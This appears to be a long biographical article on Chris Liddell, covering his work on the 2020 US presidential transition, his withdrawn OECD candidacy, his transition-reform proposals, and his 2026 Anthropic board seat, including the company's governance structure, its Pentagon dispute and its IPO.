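After ascertainment, Liddell became the direct liaison with Biden's team. He said that more than 90 per cent of agencies and their components had done the job well, and that he had telephoned some reluctant officials and persuaded them to cooperate. Others held out, and Marchick named the Department of Defense, the White House budget office and the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Liddell thought "refused" was perhaps too strong a word but agreed that some officials had done "the absolute minimum", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Transition Honcho Warns Transitions Shouldn’t Rely On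 ‘Goodwill’ Of Losing POTUS*.

The figure of 90 per cent overstates the cooperation. A new president must deal with defence and the budget early, so a refusal there matters much more than one at a minor agency. Biden's team complained of missing information on national security, the budget and vaccine preparations. Presidents Bush and Obama had told their cabinets to help their successors, but Trump had not, and Liddell said he "didn't really have the teeth" to force anyone to cooperate.

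### January 6 and the decision to stay

On 6 January 2021 Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress met to certify Biden's victory. Liddell was in the West Wing working on the transition and saw the attack on television. He told the Herald that he was horrified and "unconditionally" condemned it. He told Marchick that he would resign.

Several White House staff resigned. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, and Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, were also worried about what might happen if they left early. Marchick and Bolten urged Liddell to stay, and he agreed. "My duty was to be here," he said later, explaining that his work mattered more in the final two weeks because tensions were high.

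In a memo that week, he told presidential appointees to submit letters of resignation effective no later than noon on 20 January. This was normal practice, but an observer of transitions told the Herald that the memo should have gone out in December and that Trump's refusal to concede had delayed it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *NZ Trump aide Chris Liddell staying on* (2021).

By the outgoing administration's last morning, most of its staff had left the White House. Liddell said he was the last to go, at 11:59, as workers rolled up the carpet in the Oval Office.

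### Credit for the transition

Marchick thought Liddell deserved applause for staying, and wrote that he shuddered to think what would have happened if Liddell had left. Chris Whipple, who writes about White House history, went further in *The Fight of His Life*, a book on Biden's presidency. In an extract that Vanity Fair published in October 2022, he called Liddell "an unlikely leader of a plot to save democracy".

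Marchick was not a neutral witness, since he had helped devise the strategy, carried messages between the two sides and persuaded Liddell not to resign. But he already held this opinion at the time, and praised Liddell's "heroic work" on the day of the attack. Kaufman's account is stronger evidence because he worked for the other side and was sceptical at first.

The preparations before the election are also well documented. The councils met the law's requirements, and the agencies had briefing material ready when ascertainment finally came. Liddell did this for a president who might have dismissed him if he had taken an interest in the details. But the law already required much of this work, and career officials did a large part of it. Biden's team had also planned for a delay and a lack of cooperation, which limited the damage.

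Whipple's description is therefore too strong if it means that Liddell kept Trump from holding on to power. Liddell had no part in the court rulings or the certification of votes that settled the election, and Trump's term would have ended at noon on 20 January whoever managed the transition. Liddell helped the next government start work better prepared, which was valuable during a pandemic, when further disruption could have been dangerous.

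### The OECD candidacy

In October 2020, while Liddell was still preparing for the election, Trump nominated him to be secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies and sets common standards in areas such as tax. The nomination led to an argument in New Zealand over whether its government should also support him.

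The Green Party opposed Liddell's nomination as OECD secretary-general from the beginning. Its foreign affairs spokesperson, Golriz Ghahraman, said that "Trumpish anti-science, anti-cooperation politics" had no place in international governance and that it was dangerous to back someone who had helped lead the American response to COVID-19, according to Newshub's *Donald Trump's nomination of Kiwi Chris Liddell as OECD secretary-general divides MPs* (2020). The Greens also objected to the Trump administration's treatment of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

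The centre-right National Party supported him. Its leader, Judith Collins, called the decision a no-brainer and said Liddell would do more for New Zealand's interests than any other candidate. She dismissed the link with Trump's trade policies, saying "it wasn't Mr Liddell's administration – he was working for it" (Newstalk ZB's *National reverses its position on supporting Chris Liddell for OECD's Secretary General*). ACT, a smaller party on the right, also wanted the country to unite behind him. The prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, would say only that citizenship was one of many considerations.

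Liddell had kept a low profile during his four years in Washington, but he now gave TVNZ an hour-long interview that filled an episode of its politics programme. RNZ's *Epic interview with Trump's Kiwi* called it the longest interview with a political figure on New Zealand television for years.

The attack on the Capitol ended the right's support for Liddell. On 13 January 2021 Collins said that his ties to the administration made it difficult to see how he could uphold the OECD's commitment to democracy. David Seymour, ACT's leader, cited Liddell's "refusal to denounce the more recent events". Liddell had denounced them the week before, but Seymour admitted to RNZ that he had not seen those remarks (*National backtracks on support for Trump's NZ staffer Chris Liddell*, 2021). He had been reacting to other comments in which Liddell called the attack a "setback".

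Six days later Liddell withdrew. The chair of the selection process thanked him for "the spirit with which he has engaged", according to BusinessDesk's *US citizen Chris Liddell pulls out of OECD race*. New Zealand's government had never announced a decision. Losing support there was embarrassing, but he had a larger problem in Washington. Inside U.S. Trade's *Trump admin’s nominee for OECD head to withdraw* noted that it was unclear whether Biden would continue to back Trump's candidate.

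The Greens' strongest argument was the administration's record. Trump had withdrawn the United States from the Paris agreement and begun to leave the World Health Organization, and Liddell was a senior official throughout. As a deputy chief of staff who coordinated policy, he bore some responsibility for that record. An international organisation also has to consider whether its members will trust its leader, whatever that person believed in private.

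The case against Liddell's own conduct is weaker. He was on the White House coronavirus task force, so Ghahraman was right to connect him with the pandemic response, but membership alone does not make him responsible for its failures. He also led the White House's part in an international campaign to plant and protect a trillion trees, which is hard to reconcile with describing him as opposed to science and cooperation.

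National's reversal is harder to defend by the party's own earlier reasoning. Collins had argued in November that Liddell should not be held responsible for Trump, and nothing he had done by January weakened that argument. He was helping Biden's team take over, although few people in New Zealand knew how much. The attack made any close association with Trump far more damaging, which gave National a political reason to drop Liddell but was not evidence of misconduct.

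### "Year Zero" and the 2022 reform

Liddell drew on his experience to argue that candidates should start planning much earlier, treating the year before inauguration as the first of five years of work. He first published the argument in "The Five-Year Presidency", a 2023 National Affairs article, and expanded it in *Year Zero: The Five-Year Presidency* (2024).

Liddell argues that a new president has the best chance of passing major laws in roughly the first 200 days. To use that time, the president needs between 1,000 and 2,000 appointees ready at noon on Inauguration Day, as well as settled policies and a method for making decisions. Liddell believes that this preparation might have been possible in 75 days a century ago but no longer is, so candidates should start at least six months before the election, and preferably a year. He thinks a president seeking a second term needs a similar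 effort, because the staff are tired and the policies need fresh thought.

The book makes 50 recommendations. Perhaps the most unusual is that candidates should publicize their preparations. Campaigns normally hide them for fear of seeming arrogant, but Liddell thinks voters should treat planning as a sign of competence. In an essay for Time, he applied the same argument to national security, warning that a pandemic, a terrorist attack or an energy grid failure could come while a new team was still learning the job.

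Biden's transition partly supports this view. His team began planning in March 2020, about eight months before the election, and more than 1,000 appointees who did not need Senate approval were sworn in on the first day. Yet seven months later, only about a third of the key national security posts that did need approval had been filled. Early planning helps with the decisions a president controls, but it cannot make the Senate vote faster. It is also uncertain whether voters would reward a candidate for talking about transition planning, and Liddell said in 2024 that no candidate had ever tried.

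His other proposal came directly from the delay in 2020. On his last full day in office he called for "provisional ascertainment", which would give a president-elect security briefings and other urgent help even while the result was in dispute. Marchick's organisation also asked Congress to ensure that a late ascertainment could not interrupt essential support.

Congress changed the law in December 2022 with the Presidential Transition Improvement Act. If the losing candidate has not conceded within five days of the election, the GSA must now support both candidates' teams until the result is clear under tests in the law. Unlike Liddell's proposal, this also helps the eventual loser, but it removes the delay he had faced. In 2020 it would have given Biden's team access from about 8 November, 15 days before Murphy granted it. Liddell had also wanted more precise duties for outgoing officials,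 because earlier access is of limited use if those holding the information do only the minimum.

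## The Anthropic board seat and statements on AI

Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. The company, which develops the Claude AI models, had announced a day earlier that it was raising US$30 billion at a valuation of US$380 billion. In its statement on the appointment, Anthropic listed five existing directors: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, investor Yasmin Razavi, software entrepreneur Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

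At the time, Liddell was also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build fusion power plants, and of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American membership and research organisation. He chaired what Anthropic described as New Zealand's largest environmental foundation.

### How Anthropic chooses its board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must also consider the people the company's conduct materially affects. The law gives them wide discretion in weighing these interests, so it matters a great deal who picks the directors.

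Four of the seven board seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October the Trust appointed the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs as a trustee. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he joined Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. A fifth trustee position was vacant. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves.

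The Trust's power comes from a special type of share called Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. When Anthropic went public it had five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. The registration statement describes them as follows:

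| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
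| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the other three seats. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the founders therefore control those seats, while the Trust fills its four separately under rights it has held since February 2026. One of the Trust's seats has an additional approval requirement. Amazon and Google held 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock after the offering, but their Class N shares are non-voting, so they have no say in who sits on the board.

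Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

### Who elected Liddell

Anthropic's announcement said that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, but did not say who had elected Liddell. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out the answer from the other seats.

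Anthropic's next director was Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who brought the board to seven members. Anthropic announced that his arrival gave directors appointed by the Trust a majority. Before the IPO, holders of common shares elected two directors, the Amodeis, and holders of voting preferred shares elected one, Razavi. To have a majority, the Trust must have appointed all four of the others, Narasimhan, Hastings, Kreps and Liddell.

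The order of events leads to the same answer. If the Trust appointed Liddell, it would have had three of six directors before Narasimhan joined and four of seven after. If shareholders elected Liddell, the Trust would have had only two of six before and three of seven after, short of a majority.

The Trust very probably elected Liddell. The argument for this is fairly simple arithmetic, but it depends on having assigned the Amodeis and Razavi to the right seats. When Anthropic announced the appointments of Hastings and Narasimhan, it said the Trust had chosen them and quoted Shah on the reasons. For Liddell it quoted only Daniela Amodei, which is weak evidence that the Trust did not elect him.

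A director the Trust elects has the same legal duties as any other, but the Trust can remove him. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. According to loops, this is presumably so that the Trust can intervene through its directors.

Liddell's vote became more important in May, when Kreps resigned. The Trust had not replaced Kreps by 7 October, so for at least four months the board had three directors from the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The Trust had the right to a majority but did not have one. If its directors had disagreed with the other three, the company's charter would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

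### Explanations for the appointment

Anthropic cited Liddell's experience of governance as its reason for appointing him. Daniela Amodei said he had spent his career "at the intersection of technology, public service, and governance" and had helped organisations get those things right when the stakes were highest.

Liddell's career lends this explanation some support. When he worked at General Motors, the US Treasury was its largest shareholder. In the White House he dealt with conflicting objectives, which he later contrasted with those of a company. A public benefit corporation also has conflicting objectives, though in a milder form. Liddell also kept the 2020 handover going with little formal authority, which is useful preparation for a board whose members answer to the different groups that elect them.

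But the explanation is general enough to fit almost any experienced executive, and companies routinely praise new directors. It also leaves out AI safety, in which Liddell had no specialist background. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the choice of Liddell is consistent with that criticism. The best answer to it is that the board also has to oversee ordinary corporate matters on a very large scale, and needs someone who can question the company's spending. Zinner put Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly US$900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

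Others saw the appointment as preparation for an IPO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) described him as a finance executive who had played a key role in taking General Motors public. Few people had experience of an offering that large. Nasdaq also requires listed companies to have an audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, with at least one member who has a background in finance or accounting. Liddell, a former CFO of three large companies, meets that requirement.

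The remaining explanation was political. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) emphasised Liddell's work on technology, economic and regulatory policy as deputy chief of staff. Trump was president again, and his administration could affect Anthropic's business through government contracts, controls on chip exports and AI regulation. Liddell knew how a Trump White House reached decisions and had worked with many of the people involved. Even without lobbying anyone, he could tell the other directors how officials were likely to react to the company's decisions. His presence might also reassure Republicans who thought the company was hostile to them.

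### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over military use of Claude tested the political explanation for Liddell's appointment. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with the company. In March, weeks after Liddell's appointment, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work on security grounds.

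Anthropic responded with two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, one of them in a federal court in California. It filed the other on 9 March directly with the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said he saw little chance of resuming negotiations and that the lawsuit would not change the department's decision (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal*, 2026).

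The two courts reached different early results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and criticised the Pentagon in a 43-page decision (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm while the case continued (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

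The effect was a partial ban. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not take Defense Department contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges in Washington, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment at all. In the California case, however, the judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklist in late August, and Axios expected the government to appeal. The Washington case, which concerned a separate designation under a different law, was still pending. On 3 September the Pentagon was still classifying Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal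 Ruling* (2026).

If Anthropic appointed Liddell to improve its relations with the administration, the appointment did not achieve this in 2026. That result does not rule out the motive. The outcome also depended on much more than personal relations. Anthropic would not give up its two restrictions, the Pentagon would not accept them, and outside directors do not usually negotiate contracts.

There are better reasons to doubt that politics was Anthropic's main motive. Liddell had left government five years earlier, and by 2022 his quiet help to Biden's team was public knowledge. That help had earned him respect from transition experts in both parties, but it was not an obvious way to gain influence with Trump. If Anthropic had mainly wanted access to the president, it could have found someone closer to him.

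In August, Anthropic made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, its first chief global affairs officer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, linked the appointment to the Pentagon blacklist and to disputes over export controls. Cuéllar gave up his position as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. Anthropic may still have had a political reason for choosing Liddell in February, but by the summer it had decided it needed an executive to deal with governments full-time.

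### The record IPO

Events fit the IPO explanation much better. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, four months after Liddell joined, and published the full document in October. By then its value had risen sharply, and investors had put it at US$965 billion in a May funding round. On 20 November it completed the largest IPO on record, selling about US$81 billion of shares at US$83 each.

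Anthropic sold another US$26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. With the banks' extra shares, the sales came to nearly US$120 billion. Anthropic had already arranged some of this money. Google and AMD together paid US$12.5 billion, and Zinner calculated that their purchases reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from them by the same amount.

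Anthropic's IPO was about four times as large as General Motors' initial sale in 2010 and had a different purpose. Most of the money from the General Motors sale went to existing shareholders, whereas Anthropic's existing shareholders received only about US$2 billion and the company expected to keep about US$117 billion after fees. Anthropic needed money for its commitments, about US$70.7 billion of which was due in the twelve months after September.

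Liddell's experience was therefore relevant, though not an exact match for the task. He knew how to prepare accounts for public investors, work with banks and present an unusual company to the market. His years at Microsoft, where he dealt with large amounts of cash, borrowing and expensive acquisitions, will probably be just as useful. The purchase of aQuantive also taught him how badly a company can overpay when it fears falling behind a competitor. Anthropic is racing other AI companies and ordering computing capacity well before it needs it, and its directors have to judge whether the prices make sense.

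The sale's success is poor evidence of what any single director contributed. Executives and banks do most of the work on an IPO, while the board approves the main decisions. Investors were also eager to own shares in a leading AI company. The shares closed at US$88.91 on 20 November, about 7 per cent above the offer price.

Still, the sequence of events suggests that Liddell's financial experience was probably an important reason for choosing him. Anthropic was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars in February, and a company of that size would want directors who understood public markets before it filed. This is compatible with Daniela Amodei's explanation, because governing a listed company largely means keeping reliable accounts, disclosing information to investors and controlling spending.

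Going public makes those duties harder for a public benefit corporation. Kahn expected the IPO to put more pressure on Anthropic's unusual structure. Critics complained that the Trust and the founders' shares would leave public investors little influence over strategy, but new shareholders could still press the company to put returns ahead of caution. Liddell and the other directors must now address both concerns.

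### What Liddell has said about AI

When he joined the board, Liddell said his career had taught him that "the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves". He called Anthropic's effort to build capable and responsible AI "critical for our future".

The idea is plausible and fits his experience of the 2020 handover, after which he proposed specific changes to the law. His statement for Anthropic was less specific and could support strict regulation of AI, voluntary rules within companies or simply a competent board.

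Liddell's remark is also close to what others have said on joining Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment to the Trust in July, he said that AI's effects would depend partly on the institutions built around it. Narasimhan spoke of technology's potential "when deployed responsibly". People who accept such posts naturally agree with the company's stated aims, so the remark is a better guide to why Liddell was comfortable joining than to how he would vote on a difficult question.

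In New Zealand he has put more emphasis on the speed and scale of change. In a video interview, NZ Herald's *The AI tsunami and how NZ should ride it*, he said the AI revolution was "not a knowledge wave" but a tsunami, bringing exceptional opportunities and challenges. Older viewers would have known the phrase from "Catching the Knowledge Wave", a 2001 Auckland conference about how New Zealand could move towards an economy based more on skills and technology. Liddell was running Carter Holt Harvey at the time.

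The comparison makes AI sound like something that will reach a country whether or not the country chooses to pursue it. For New Zealand, which has no leading AI company, that would make preparation urgent whatever its government thinks of the technology. Liddell is well placed to see how fast AI is developing, but he also has a duty to a company that sells it. A warning that countries must act quickly is good for that company's business, so evidence for the size of the change has to come from other sources.
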